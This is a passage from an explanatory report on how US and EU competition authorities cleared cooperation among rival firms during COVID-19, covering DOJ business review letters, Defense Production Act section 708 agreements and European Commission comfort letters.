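The next request came from farming. When COVID-19 closed meat plants, hogs that waited too long for slaughter grew too heavy for the plants' standard equipment, and farmers could not sell them. Farmers generally lacked the equipment and knowledge to kill large numbers of animals humanely, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) was setting up a programme to help them.

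The National Pork Producers Council, the farmers' trade association, wanted to assist the USDA and to advise its members on how to kill and dispose of hogs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited* (2020) clears both activities, on different grounds.

The Division again applied the test for federally directed work to the USDA programme. Its reasoning is less convincing here than in the distributors' case. The test requires that an agreement or policy compel the conduct, but each farmer would decide alone whether to kill any hogs and how many. The USDA would only tell farmers where to take the hogs. The Division seems to have accepted direction within a federal programme as sufficient, even though farmers kept the most important commercial decision.

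The Division wrote that the association could share information with its members on methods, protocols, equipment and processors even if no agency had directed it to, because such information was not competitively sensitive. Instructions for disposing of a carcass legally, for example, do not reveal a farmer's prices. The Division expressed no view on whether meat packers could share information with the authorities, or on whether the plan complied with the Packers and Stockyards Act, a separate law on the livestock trade.

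### Antibody makers share their spare capacity

In the July 2020 request, the Division applied its reasoning to a case with much less government involvement. Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK were each working on monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory copies of natural proteins that can target a virus. Some already competed with each other in medicines for asthma, leukaemia and other diseases.

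Companies make antibodies by growing living cells in steel tanks of 5,000 to 20,000 litres. Few plants in the world can do this on an industrial scale, and adapting one to a particular antibody can take several months. A manufacturer therefore usually waits until a drug looks likely to succeed before preparing a plant, but in 2020 that delay would have led to more deaths. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eli Lilly and Company, AbCellera Biologics, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech, and GSK* (2020) cites an estimate that the country would need at least 25 million doses of a COVID-19 antibody. In 2019 Americans had used about 53 million doses of all monoclonal antibodies. No single manufacturer could meet the new demand, even if it stopped making everything else.

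Eli Lilly and the five other companies wanted to prepare before anyone knew whose COVID-19 antibody would work. They proposed to tell each other which plants they might make available for antibody production and when, what equipment and processes those plants used, and what raw materials they had. If Amgen's antibody failed and AstraZeneca's succeeded, AstraZeneca would already know whether an Amgen plant could produce it.

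Sharing capacity information among rivals is risky because a manufacturer of a cancer drug that knows its competitors' plants are full can raise its price without fear of being undercut. The Division therefore gave weight to the plan's purpose, which was to increase output, and to the fact that each company would disclose only the capacity it had independently decided it could spare for COVID-19. A manufacturer with four tanks might tell the others that one was free from September, without saying what it was making in the other three. Competitors could still guess at the rest, but they would learn much less than from a full production plan.

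The companies also offered four safeguards, written for this plan:

- They would use the exchange only to speed up the production of safe and effective COVID-19 antibodies.
- It would last only as long as the crisis required.
- Each company would keep making its own decisions on customers, sales terms and investment in new capacity.
- They would not share input costs, production costs or the prices of treatments.

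The U.S. Department of Justice applied the rule of reason throughout and described the plan as a kind of collaboration that antitrust law should encourage. Because the companies were not combining their research, each still had a reason to develop the best treatment it could. They had been discussing expected demand with HHS, but no agency was to direct or supervise the exchange. World Law Group (2020), a network of law firms, noted that this letter, unlike the first two, did not involve direct collaboration with the government. The letter is therefore the best evidence among the six that the Division would clear an exchange of sensitive information among large competitors without an official present, although demand in this case far exceeded what any of the companies could supply.

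### Hair braiders and a review without a deadline

The smallest applicant was the ecoHair Braiders Association, whose approximately 350 members made up fewer than 10 percent of hair braiders in Minnesota and fewer than 1 percent in any other state. Braiding can take a long time and involve several people working on one customer, so the risk of infection was high.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Business Review Request from the ecoHair Braiders Association* (2020) cleared the association's plan in only about two pages. The association planned to advise braiders on following health rules, offer online courses about reopening, and hold question-and-answer sessions on matters such as where to find masks. Members could ignore the advice without being punished by the association. No agency directed these activities. The Division expressed no opinion on whether the safety measures were any good.

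The letter also casts doubt on the Justice Department's later statement that all six reviews met the seven-day target. In a footnote, Delrahim wrote that a seven-day review was "not appropriate here" but did not explain why. He still used the expedited procedure and gave the association the same one-year term.

### Common standards for plasma

The last letter went to Baxalta, Emergent BioSolutions, Grifols and CSL Plasma, which were developing treatments from the blood plasma of people who had recovered from COVID-19. The government was paying blood banks to collect this plasma for direct transfusion, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of HHS, wanted to pass any surplus to the four companies. But each company had its own requirements for testing, labelling and storage, and could not use plasma that didn't meet them.

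BARDA therefore planned to write one set of quality standards that suited all four. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Request for COVID-19-Related Business Review Letter* (2021) describes the procedure. BARDA would write a draft and send it to the companies, and each would send its comments to BARDA alone. BARDA would then combine the comments into a new draft, so that no company could easily tell who had asked for which change, and hold at least one joint meeting to settle the text. The companies would speak to each other directly only with a BARDA official present, and their lawyers would attend any live discussion. BARDA would make the final decision and present the standards to the blood banks and the Food and Drug Administration for approval.

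This was tighter control than in any of the earlier cases, but the Division did not rely on immunity. It analysed the whole plan under the rule of reason and found little risk, mainly because the information was technical and most of the standards followed from existing federal regulations. It acknowledged that even technical information can help competitors collude, for instance to cap quality, but saw no sign of that here.

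The Division also left open whether Noerr-Pennington applied. In a footnote, it cited a court decision holding that the doctrine does not protect competitors who act on an anticompetitive proposal before the government adopts it. In the plasma case, the four companies could safely ask BARDA for a standard, but could not assume the doctrine would protect them if they imposed one on blood banks themselves.

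The letter carries the date 12 January 2021, and not 21 January, the date given in *Expedited Antitrust Review of COVID-19-Related Requests*.

### How the answers compare

| Applicant | Request and answer | Cooperation cleared | Role of government | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmerisourceBergen | 14 April and 20 April 2020 | Finding medicines and supplies and delivering them to hotspots | FEMA and HHS direct most of the work | The distributors' six safeguards; no help with prices |
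| National Pork Producers Council | 8 May and 15 May 2020 | Killing and disposing of unsaleable hogs; advice on methods | USDA directs where hogs go; no direction needed for advice | Each farmer decides how many hogs to kill; no sensitive information |
| Eli Lilly and five other antibody companies | 15 July and 23 July 2020 | Sharing information on plants, spare capacity and raw materials | Discussions with HHS, but no direction | Only capacity available for COVID-19; no costs or prices; independent decisions |
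| ecoHair Braiders Association | Answer on 27 October 2020 | Health guidance, courses and question sessions | None | Voluntary advice; no sensitive information |
| Baxalta, Emergent, Grifols and CSL Plasma | 5 January and 12 January 2021 | Helping to write common quality standards | BARDA leads, attends and decides | Technical information only; first comments go to BARDA alone |

The antibody companies received their answer after eight days, which may still have met the target if their initial request was incomplete.

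Some conditions recur in all six letters. The cooperation had to serve a need the pandemic had created. The applicants kept control of their own businesses outside the project and promised not to exchange prices or other sensitive information with competitors, except that the antibody makers could exchange information about their spare capacity. In each case the Division could describe how the cooperation would bring the public more goods or services, or bring them sooner.

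Government direction was common but not essential. It was the main factor in the Department's decisions on both groups of distributors and the USDA programme, and it reduced the risk in the plasma case. The antibody makers and the hair braiders had almost no government direction. The braiders exchanged nothing sensitive, but the antibody makers wanted to share sensitive information and had to show why they needed each category and how they would limit it.

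Lent and Keskey suggest that other businesses can use the letters as a guide to what the agencies are unlikely to challenge, because the agencies say they approved under the fast procedure only what they would have approved under the ordinary one. This reasoning is persuasive for the farmers' advice on methods, which would probably be lawful in any year, but less so for the distributors and the antibody makers, because the Division repeatedly relied on the emergency to explain why the benefits were so large.

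The perfect approval record also calls for some caution, because companies choose what to submit and lawyers can advise clients with doubtful plans not to ask. The five expedited letters were also only part of the Division's output in 2020. Lent and Keskey count three ordinary letters, on joint purchasing by optometrists, a bidding platform for television commercials and a pool of 5G patents, and an update to an older letter on technical standards. With the five expedited letters, these make up the nine in Morrison Foerster's figure for that year.

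### Plans that could reduce output

Two of the six plans involved reducing supply, at least temporarily, which is normally among the effects antitrust enforcers most want to prevent.

Farmers who agreed to kill hogs to reduce the meat supply and raise prices would be running a cartel. The U.S. Department of Justice accepted the pork producers' plan because it covered only animals that could not be sold because of the plant closures, and because each farmer would decide alone how many to kill. The Department warned that it would have "serious concerns" if meat processors or others in the industry coordinated to restrict output. It also told the antibody makers that it would be concerned if they jointly moved capacity away from other medicines to reduce the supply of those medicines or raise their prices.

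The hair braiders' guidelines went further in one respect, since they might lead healthy businesses to serve fewer customers. A salon that kept its braiders two metres apart would have to offer fewer appointments. The U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged this but saw no problem, because the guidelines did not appear to limit anyone's independent decisions and could help salons reopen sooner and more safely, which would eventually increase output. The association had not proposed a binding agreement among braiders to close their salons or limit appointments, so the Department did not consider one.

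## What a letter did not protect against, and the law that did

A letter from the Department of Justice stated only how the Department itself intended to enforce the law. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue, and a company that strayed from the project it had described lost the Department's assurance too. The Defense Production Act offered a defence that companies could use in court against the Department, customers and states. But companies could not start the process for obtaining that defence themselves, and FEMA took about seven months to produce a working plan for protective equipment.

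### What a company with a letter still risked

The Department of Justice (2020) called its answer to the five medical distributors a "current enforcement intention in the exercise of its prosecutorial discretion". A later head of the Antitrust Division could have taken a different view before the year was up. The plasma companies received their letter eight days before a new president took office in January 2021, though the new administration does not appear to have withdrawn any of the six letters. The Division has never prosecuted conduct that companies fully disclosed, so companies were more likely to be told to stop halfway through a project than to be prosecuted.

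Private suits were a more serious gap. Suppose a hospital chain paid 30 percent more for gowns in June 2020 and suspected that the distributors had agreed on the increase. Federal law generally gives private plaintiffs four years to sue, so the chain could have filed in 2023, two years after the letter expired. A judge might have found the Department's reasoning persuasive but would have decided on the evidence, including emails the Division never saw in its five-day review. The published letter would even have helped the chain by showing which companies had cooperated and what they had promised not to do. A state attorney general could also have sued under the state's own antitrust law, which the Department does not enforce.

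The distributors could have defended against such a suit by claiming immunity for work that a federal agency compels and supervises. That immunity comes from court decisions, so they could have invoked it against any plaintiff, with or without a letter, but they would have had to prove that FEMA directed the conduct in dispute. No agency directed the antibody makers, so they could only have argued that their exchange of information was reasonable.

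Plans also change in an emergency. The Department relied on the facts the distributors presented, and it limited the letter to conduct strictly related to the pandemic or arising directly from it. If somebody on a call about masks raised a shortage of saline after a factory fire, the letter did not cover the rest of the conversation. It also did not cover a sixth distributor that joined in May. The companies had to judge each time whether a change was large enough to justify another request.

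### How an agreement under section 708 comes into force

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 708 of the Act lets companies make "voluntary agreements" with each other under government sponsorship. The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the Department of Defense in a military emergency. Subsection (j) of section 708 is the only part of the Act that creates an antitrust defence, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

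The government has to complete several steps before companies can rely on that defence:

1. The President finds that there may be a direct threat to the national defence or to the programmes that prepare for it. The President can delegate the power to sponsor an agreement, and in 2020 it passed through the Secretary of Homeland Security to FEMA's administrator.
2. The sponsor obtains the Attorney General's approval to begin consulting companies. The Attorney General consults the FTC chair before giving it.
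3. The sponsor holds a meeting with interested parties, which FEMA opened to the public and combined with a call for written comments.
4. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary for the national defence.
5. The Attorney General, again after consulting the FTC chair, reviews the text and publishes a finding on its effect on competition.
6. The companies that the sponsor has invited sign the agreement.

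A virus can threaten the national defence in this sense because Congress has widened the term over the years. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 report by the congressional audit office, explains that the term now includes emergency preparedness under the main disaster relief statute and the protection of critical infrastructure.

The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020) sets out the test the Attorney General applied in the fifth step. He had to find that the purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through an agreement with less anticompetitive effect, or without any agreement. The Antitrust Division, by contrast, issued the six business review letters because it expected the benefits to outweigh any harm to competition. Under section 708, the Attorney General can accept an agreement that clearly restricts competition if no less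 restrictive option would achieve the purpose. European law similarly requires every restriction to be indispensable.

### Plans of action, meetings and records

Companies that signed the pandemic agreement, FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), could work with competitors under it only after FEMA activated a plan of action, which sets out how companies will carry out the agreement for a particular product or task. For each plan, the Attorney General had to repeat the finding on competition, and each company needed another invitation and had to sign again.

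A plan of action could authorise cooperation that the distributors' letter allowed only at FEMA's direction, such as dividing scarce supplies among regions. It could also include a joint manufacturing strategy. FEMA kept the final decision on all these measures and could act only as far as the pandemic required.

A FEMA official had to call each meeting under the agreement or approve it in advance, set the agenda and send a written record to the participants, the Attorney General and the FTC chair. FEMA also had to announce meetings in the *Federal Register*. If it closed one to the public, it had to publish the reasons within ten days. It closed the meetings that put the agreement into practice because companies might have to disclose trade secrets and it feared that open meetings would discourage them from taking part (FEMA, 2022).

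Companies had to keep all minutes, drafts and messages connected with the agreement for five years and hand them over to FEMA, the Attorney General or the FTC chair on request. Officials from the two antitrust agencies could attend any meeting and ask to review any proposed action. The medical distributors' letter had not even required minutes of their private calls.

In return, participants could discuss more than companies with letters could, since those companies had promised not to exchange prices. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement with Private Industry to Respond to Pandemics* (2021) lists manufacturing capacity and "pricing considerations" among the permitted subjects. Participants would normally send sensitive data only to FEMA, which would combine the figures and remove company names before passing them on. But FEMA could ask competitors to share data directly, under close supervision,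 when it considered this necessary.

### What a participant has to prove

The defence applies to civil and criminal cases, under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The participant bears the burden of proof and must show that:

- it acted in the course of developing or carrying out the agreement or a plan of action;
- it complied with section 708 and the rules made under it;
- it followed the terms of the agreement and any relevant plan;
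- the agreement or plan specified the action or included it within its scope, unless the participant was still helping to develop one of them.

The other side can defeat the defence by showing that the participant acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

Suppose two glove distributors divided the western states between them in January 2021 because a plan of action provided for it and FEMA directed them to. A hospital in Nevada later sues them under state law. The distributors should win if they produce the plan, FEMA's instruction and the minutes. If they had instead agreed on the division at a private lunch the week before, they would probably lose the defence because no official had approved the meeting, even if FEMA endorsed the same division afterwards.

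The defence does not stop anybody from suing. A participant may still spend years and a good deal of money before a court accepts the defence, but can argue from a written plan instead of from the effects on a market. FEMA and the Attorney General can each change or end the agreement at any time, or remove a participant. The defence remains available for what a company did before the agreement ended, but not for anything it does afterwards.

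### FEMA's pandemic agreement

FEMA opened the process with FEMA's *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020), five weeks after the medical distributors had received their letter.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since FEMA's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | FEMA announces a public meeting | 0 |
| 21 May | Public meeting | 9 |
| 5 June | Comment period closes, with 34 comments | 24 |
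| 31 July | Attorney General makes the finding on competition | 80 |
| 17 August | FEMA publishes the agreement | 97 |
| 8 December | FEMA publishes the first plan of action, for protective equipment | 210 |

The agreement took a little over three months and the first plan almost seven. The Department of Justice had answered the requests whose dates are known in five to eight days. More than half of FEMA's 210 days came after the agreement was in place, so the public consultation does not explain most of the delay. A shortage of staff may have contributed. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that FEMA acknowledged it may have had too few trained people to manage its use of the Act during the pandemic.

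Once the plan was ready, the work moved quickly. FEMA (2020) held three two-hour web meetings with participants between 14 and 18 December.

FEMA's fact sheet mentions distributors, manufacturers and industry associations among those who had joined by January 2021, but does not name them. Only organisations with significant national capacity and an invitation from FEMA could join. Participants paid their own costs and could leave with 15 days' notice.

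The plan for protective equipment had a separate subcommittee for each type of product. FEMA's *Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2021), published on 28 May 2021, announced four more plans, one of them for diagnostic test kits. Another plan followed in February 2022 to coordinate health care supply chains across different kinds of transport. In March and April 2022, FEMA (2022) scheduled meetings under a plan for medicines and related devices.

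Section 708 limits an agreement to five years unless the government renews it. The pandemic agreement was still running in January 2025, when FEMA (2025) held a meeting with one hour open to the public and one hour for signatories only. The agreement was due to expire that August. Renewal required the Attorney General's approval, and it is unclear whether FEMA obtained it. GAO examined seven departments' use of the Act, and only one of them, Homeland Security, had set up a new voluntary agreement since 2018, which it did through FEMA.

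### The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act

In their March 2020 statement, the DOJ and FTC also offered to help the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) use the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006. Section 405 of that Act lets the Secretary of HHS meet with companies that develop vaccines, treatments and similar products for health emergencies. The Attorney General can then grant a limited antitrust exemption for agreements that come out of those meetings.

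It is unclear whether any company received such an exemption for COVID-19. The antibody makers would have been natural candidates, but they asked the Department of Justice for a letter instead. Congress put a time limit on the exemption power, so a company that wanted to use it in a future emergency would first need to check whether Congress had extended it.

### Section 708 in late 2026

Section 708 is in force in December 2026. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress regularly renews it, but the Congressional Research Service lists section 708 among four provisions that do not expire. The rest of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president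 signed the funding bill containing this extension in early September.

Section 708 would stay in force after another lapse, but it could be harder to use. The Act's definition of national defence and the confidentiality rule that FEMA relied on to protect company data are in other sections that are not permanent. Without the definition, lawyers might argue about whether a disease or an industrial accident still counts as a matter of national defence.

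H.R. 7688, a House bill, would extend the expiring parts to 2031 and add public health emergencies to the definition. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by mid-August.

The government used section 708 as recently as 11 June 2026, when President Trump made the required finding of a possible direct threat, citing limited production capacity and fragile supply chains for weapons. He authorised the defence secretary to pursue voluntary agreements with industry, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*.

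### When to ask for a letter and when to wait for an agreement

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors share technical advice or help write a quality standard | Letter, if they need anything | A plaintiff would struggle to show any harm |
| The work must begin within days or will end within weeks | Letter | An agreement would probably arrive too late |
| No federal agency wants to sponsor the project | Letter | Companies cannot start a voluntary agreement themselves |
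| Competitors need to divide customers or territories | Voluntary agreement | Without federal direction, this could be illegal per se and lead to treble damages |
| Competitors need to discuss prices with each other | Voluntary agreement | The 2020 letters did not cover this |
| Some buyers will pay more or receive less | Voluntary agreement | Those buyers have a reason to sue |

The choice also depends on how much control a company will give up. A company that receives a letter keeps running its own project within the limits it described. One that joins a voluntary agreement works under an agency that makes the final decisions and can demand the company's records. A large distributor with many customers who might sue may accept that, but a small laboratory that wants to share a testing method probably should not.

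A company can also rely on a letter first and a plan of action later. The medical distributors' letter ran until April 2021 and the plan for protective equipment began in December 2020, so a company covered by both could have started work at once and gained the statutory defence eight months later. Private parties could still have sued over its cooperation during those eight months, because the defence does not cover work done before the agreement. The riskiest parts of a project, such as dividing territories, should therefore wait for the plan of action unless the delay would harm patients.

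A government can shorten the delay in granting legal protection only by preparing in advance. FEMA wrote its agreement for pandemics in general, so for five years a new outbreak would have required only a new plan of action, though even that step had taken 113 days in 2020. British ministers could act faster by issuing orders that excluded specified agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements, and Australia's competition authority could authorise cooperation when companies applied.

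## How the European Commission cleared urgent cooperation

In 2020 the European Commission still left firms to judge for themselves whether they met the conditions of Article 101(3). But it also published guidance on shortages and sent two comfort letters telling the recipients that the cooperation they had described raised no concern under stated conditions. For some farm products, it went further and issued regulations that lifted the ban on anticompetitive agreements, even agreements to produce less.

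### The joint statement of 23 March 2020

The first response at European level was a joint statement by the European Competition Network (2020), which consists of the Commission and the national competition authorities. The authority that enforces the same rules in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined the statement. The Dutch authority (ACM) had published a similar text on 18 March. According to ACM's *European competition authorities and oversight during the Coronavirus crisis*, it then helped draft the European version so that every member state would take the same approach.

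The authorities accepted that companies might need to cooperate to supply scarce products and distribute them fairly. They promised not to "actively intervene" against necessary and temporary measures to avoid a shortage. Schoenherr's *National agencies will not actively intervene in necessary company cooperation* quotes their reasoning that such measures would either not restrict competition or bring efficiencies that most likely outweighed the restriction. Companies in doubt could ask for informal guidance. JD Supra's *Impact of COVID-19* reports that the authorities also encouraged manufacturers to set maximum resale prices, which can stop shops from exploiting a shortage.

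The Commission had taken a harder line after the financial crash of 2008. Monti recalls in *Business Cooperation in Times of Emergency* that Neelie Kroes, then the competition commissioner, spoke of "tough love" for troubled firms that wanted to restrain competition.

But the statement was short and general. A drug maker could infer that sharing lorries with a rival was safe, but not whether it could tell the rival how much sedative it had in stock.

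### Pooling figures through a trade body

The European Commission issued its *Temporary Framework for assessing antitrust issues related to business cooperation* on 8 April 2020 (Official Journal C 116 I, p. 7). The framework applied to cooperation that would relieve shortages of essential products and services, above all medicines and medical equipment. Companies from other industries could use it if they were converting their production lines to make scarce goods. It was narrower than the American agencies' text, which addressed businesses in any sector that were responding to the emergency. For example, it did not cover airlines that wanted to agree on which empty routes to cut, although the Commission said it might extend the framework to other forms of cooperation.

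Several companies and trade associations had already asked the Commission about hospital medicines, and it built its criteria around their plans. The least risky plans gave a task to a trade association, an independent adviser or service provider, or a public body. That body could:

- coordinate joint transport of raw materials;
- help identify which essential medicines might run short;
- add up the companies' production and capacity figures without passing on any company's own;
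- model demand in each member state and find the gaps in supply;
- tell the companies the size of a gap, and ask each one separately whether it could help fill it.

The Commission said that these activities raised no antitrust concern if the companies had sufficient safeguards, such as a rule that no individual company's data flowed back to its competitors.

Suppose four makers of a muscle relaxant tell their trade association that they can produce 1, 2, 3 and 4 million ampoules in May. The association forecasts that hospitals will need 14 million, so it tells all four that Europe is 4 million short and asks each in confidence how much more it could make. The makers learn the size of the gap but not what the others can produce. The method works less well with two makers, because each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

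### Deciding together which factory makes what

Some shortages needed closer cooperation. If every manufacturer rushes to make the same sedative, hospitals may run out of an antibiotic that nobody is making. Factories also lose time cleaning machinery when they switch between medicines. Suppose two plants each lose one week in five this way. If each instead makes a single medicine without interruption, their combined output rises by a quarter. To arrange this, the owners have to tell each other about their capacity and stocks and agree who makes what.

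The European Commission acknowledged that such exchanges and coordination are problematic in normal circumstances. During the outbreak it would accept them on three conditions:

1. The companies had designed the measures to increase output in the most efficient way to address or avoid a shortage of essential products, and the measures were objectively necessary for that.
2. They were temporary, and applied only while there was a risk of shortage or, in any event, during the outbreak.
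3. They did not go beyond what was strictly necessary to address or avoid the shortage.

The companies also had to keep records of all their exchanges and agreements and show them to the Commission on request. In the example of the two plants, the owners could share production schedules for the two medicines, but they would have struggled to justify sharing customer lists.

The first condition excluded any plan that aimed to reduce output. According to the International Competition Network's *Horizontal Cooperation and Crisis Cartels at times of COVID-19* (2022), an interim report by competition agencies on their own work, most authorities did not permit price fixing or cuts in output, and some, including the Commission, explicitly required output to increase. The Commission recognised that raising production of one medicine might reduce production of others, so it was willing to accept such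 a reduction as a side effect of relieving a shortage.

The Commission said that cooperation which met the conditions would either comply with EU competition law or, because of the emergency and the cooperation's temporary nature, not be an enforcement priority. Meeting the conditions therefore did not guarantee that the cooperation was lawful, which could matter if a customer later sued one of the companies. The customer would have no case if the agreement complied with Article 101, but the agreement might still be unlawful if the Commission had only chosen not to prioritize enforcement.

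### How much a government request counted

The European Commission treated it as a relevant factor in companies' favour if a public authority encouraged or coordinated their cooperation, or set up the framework for it. An authority could also make an "imperative request" that companies cooperate temporarily, for instance to organise production and delivery so that hospitals could keep treating COVID-19 patients. The Commission wrote that cooperation in response to such a request "is allowed", and it attached none of the three conditions to that statement.

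The Commission did not define "imperative request" or list the authorities that could make one. A health minister's televised appeal for drug makers to work together is probably only encouragement, while an instruction to five named producers to agree a delivery plan by Friday looks much more like an imperative request. Because the term was undefined, companies had good reason to get the request in writing.

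The Commission's text carries less authority than the immunity that the Justice Department recognised for the American distributors, which came from court decisions. That immunity covered work that a federal agency directed and supervised, while the Commission's text doesn't mention supervision. As a post on LexBlog pointed out, the text does not formally exempt cooperation, as some British legislation did, and competition law could still apply to the companies' efforts. A national court could have disagreed with the Commission about what an imperative request allowed.

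### Asking the Commission for an answer

Companies that were unsure could write to a dedicated mailbox for informal guidance. According to the International Competition Network, the request had to describe the firms and products concerned, the scope and set-up of the cooperation, the aspects that might raise concerns under EU law, and the benefits, and explain why the cooperation was necessary and proportionate. European applicants therefore had to point out possible legal problems in their own plans, whereas the American list had asked mostly for facts from which staff could judge market power.

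The Commission set no deadline for its replies and would put them in a comfort letter only "exceptionally and at its own discretion". Such letters had been common before the current system of self-assessment began in 2004, when the Commission said there was "no place any more" for them, according to Bristows' *European Commission resurrects comfort letters to combat COVID-19*.

### The letter to Medicines for Europe

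The Commission issued the first new letter on Wednesday 8 April 2020, the same day it published the framework. The letter went to Medicines for Europe, a trade association whose member companies supply more than 67 percent of all medicines in Europe, according to Bristows. The association had made its submission two days earlier, although it had already been in contact with the Commission.

In the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2020), Olivier Guersent, the head of its competition department, described the shortage of drugs for COVID-19 patients on ventilators, who need large amounts of sedatives, muscle relaxants, strong painkillers and drugs that raise blood pressure. Hospitals and distributors could not predict demand, so they might order large quantities as a precaution and make the shortage worse.

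The manufacturers wanted to model demand together, find out what capacity and stocks existed, and move production and supplies to where patients needed them. They might also supply each other with active ingredients. They planned to identify together which factory should switch to which medicine, and to adjust the plan as some drugs ran short and others piled up. In ordinary times, a competition authority could suspect manufacturers with such a plan of dividing the market.

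Guersent replied that, in the exceptional circumstances, the cooperation did not raise concerns under Article 101. He did not rely on the weaker ground that it was not an enforcement priority. One of his reasons for finding no concerns was that the Commission had asked for the cooperation. On 2 April two commissioners had called on drug makers to increase capacity and work together, and the Commission's health department had asked them to discuss the plan. The Commission would also host and steer the discussions.

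The association accepted four safeguards:

- Any pharmaceutical manufacturer could join.
- The participants would keep minutes of all meetings and give the Commission copies of any agreements between them.
- Manufacturers would exchange confidential information only where this was indispensable. The association or an outside party would collect the companies' data and pass it on only as totals, and the Commission would offer a controlled forum for any sensitive discussion that was still necessary.
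- The cooperation would end when the risk of shortages had passed, including the risk from a second wave, and the Commission could tell the association when that was.

The letter did not protect any discussion of prices. Its protection also depended on a promise that participants would not unduly raise their prices beyond what higher costs justified. This limit applied to each company's own prices, even if it had never discussed them with a competitor. If the cost of making an ampoule of sedative rose from €2 to €2.30, a participant could add 30 cents to its price, but it could have lost the letter's protection if it doubled the price because hospitals were desperate.

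The American distributors had made a similar promise about prices, but they did not have to keep minutes or admit other companies. The European letter required stricter record-keeping but allowed more cooperation. It let manufacturers plan together which factories would make which medicines, whereas the American antibody makers could only tell each other about spare capacity.

Adrian van den Hoven, the association's director general, thanked the Commission and promised to comply fully, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *EU Provides Guidance on Drug Supplies in the Wake of COVID-19*. The Commission published the letter three weeks later, on 29 April.

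### The vaccine matchmaking event

A year later, the bottleneck was vaccine production. The Commission hosted an online event on 29 and 31 March 2021 where vaccine developers could meet companies with spare factories, raw materials or equipment. More than 300 companies from 25 member states took part, according to the European Commission's *Daily News 29 / 03 / 2021* (2021).

Participants met in 20-minute video calls that nobody else could listen to. Most were potential customers and suppliers of each other, but some were direct competitors. Ecorys and SPI, the two firms that organised the event for the Commission, therefore asked for a comfort letter. They first contacted the competition department on 19 March and received the European Commission's *Comfort letter* (2021) on 25 March, four days before the event.

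Guersent accepted the meetings because they were meant to increase the overall output of vaccines. In any meeting, the companies could exchange confidential information only if it was indispensable to solving supply problems linked to COVID-19. Direct competitors could not share any confidential information about their competing products, including prices, costs, sales, customers and investment plans. They also had to record the topics they discussed. If two competitors thought they could not increase production without such an exchange, they had to ask the Commission for guidance at least 24 hours beforehand. The organisers were to keep a list of which companies had met.

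If two vaccine developers met on a Monday, they could discuss their shared difficulty finding glass vials, but they could not tell each other how many doses they expected to sell in the autumn. If they wanted to compare expansion plans on Wednesday, they had to write to the Commission by Tuesday.

The companies had to keep only a note of the topics discussed, not full minutes, so the Commission relied on their honesty more than in the first case. This was acceptable because it had cleared much less. The letter covered the conversations but not the deals that might follow, so a developer that found a factory at the event still had to judge for itself whether the production contract complied with competition law.

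### What the comfort letters were worth in court

*The Resurrection of the Comfort Letter* (Ünekbaş, 2022) argues that the revived comfort letters had a weak legal basis. Before 2004, a comfort letter was a quicker alternative to a formal exemption, which the Commission can no longer grant. The Commission can formally decide that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, but only on its own initiative. It appears never to have done so, according to Noerr's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance*.

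Older case law gave recipients of comfort letters little protection. In the *Perfumes* cases of 1980, the Court of Justice held that national courts may take a comfort letter into account but are not bound by it. In *Langnese-Iglo* (1995), the EU's lower court allowed the Commission to reopen a case it had closed with such a letter. Publishing the Commission's view did not help much either. In *Van den Bergh Foods* (2003), the court saw nothing unlawful in the Commission publicly taking a favourable view of a company's distribution agreements, then bringing proceedings two years later because the agreements had not had the expected results.

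In practice the letters were probably safer than these cases suggest. Ünekbaş acknowledges that national courts rarely questioned a comfort letter, and cites an English judgment that gave one considerable weight. The Commission also consulted the national authorities before sending each of the two pandemic letters, so those authorities were unlikely to take action themselves. A hospital that sued over the sedatives would have had to attack a plan that the Commission had requested and was steering. Ünekbaş accepts the use of letters in the health emergency, and agrees that the Commission's existing guidance procedure was too slow for it. He objects mainly to later letters on cloud computing and car emissions, neither of which was urgent.

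### Farmers who could agree to produce less

On 30 April 2020 the Commission gave farmers much firmer protection. Restaurants, canteens and flower markets had closed, leaving the growers who supplied them with crops they could not sell. Article 222 of Regulation 1308/2013, the EU's main regulation on farm markets, lets the Commission authorise agreements among producers during a "severe market imbalance". While an authorisation is in force, the ban in Article 101(1) does not apply to agreements that meet the authorisation's conditions.

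| Sector | The market in spring 2020 | What producers could agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Potatoes for processing | Futures prices in April were 90 percent below January's | Withdrawing or destroying stocks, giving them away, storing them, finding other uses, joint promotion, planning production |
| Live plants and flowers | Demand in the EU had fallen by 80 percent | Withdrawing or destroying stocks, giving them away, joint promotion, planning production |
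| Milk | The estimated wholesale price of raw milk had fallen 24 percent in two months | Planning how much raw milk to produce |

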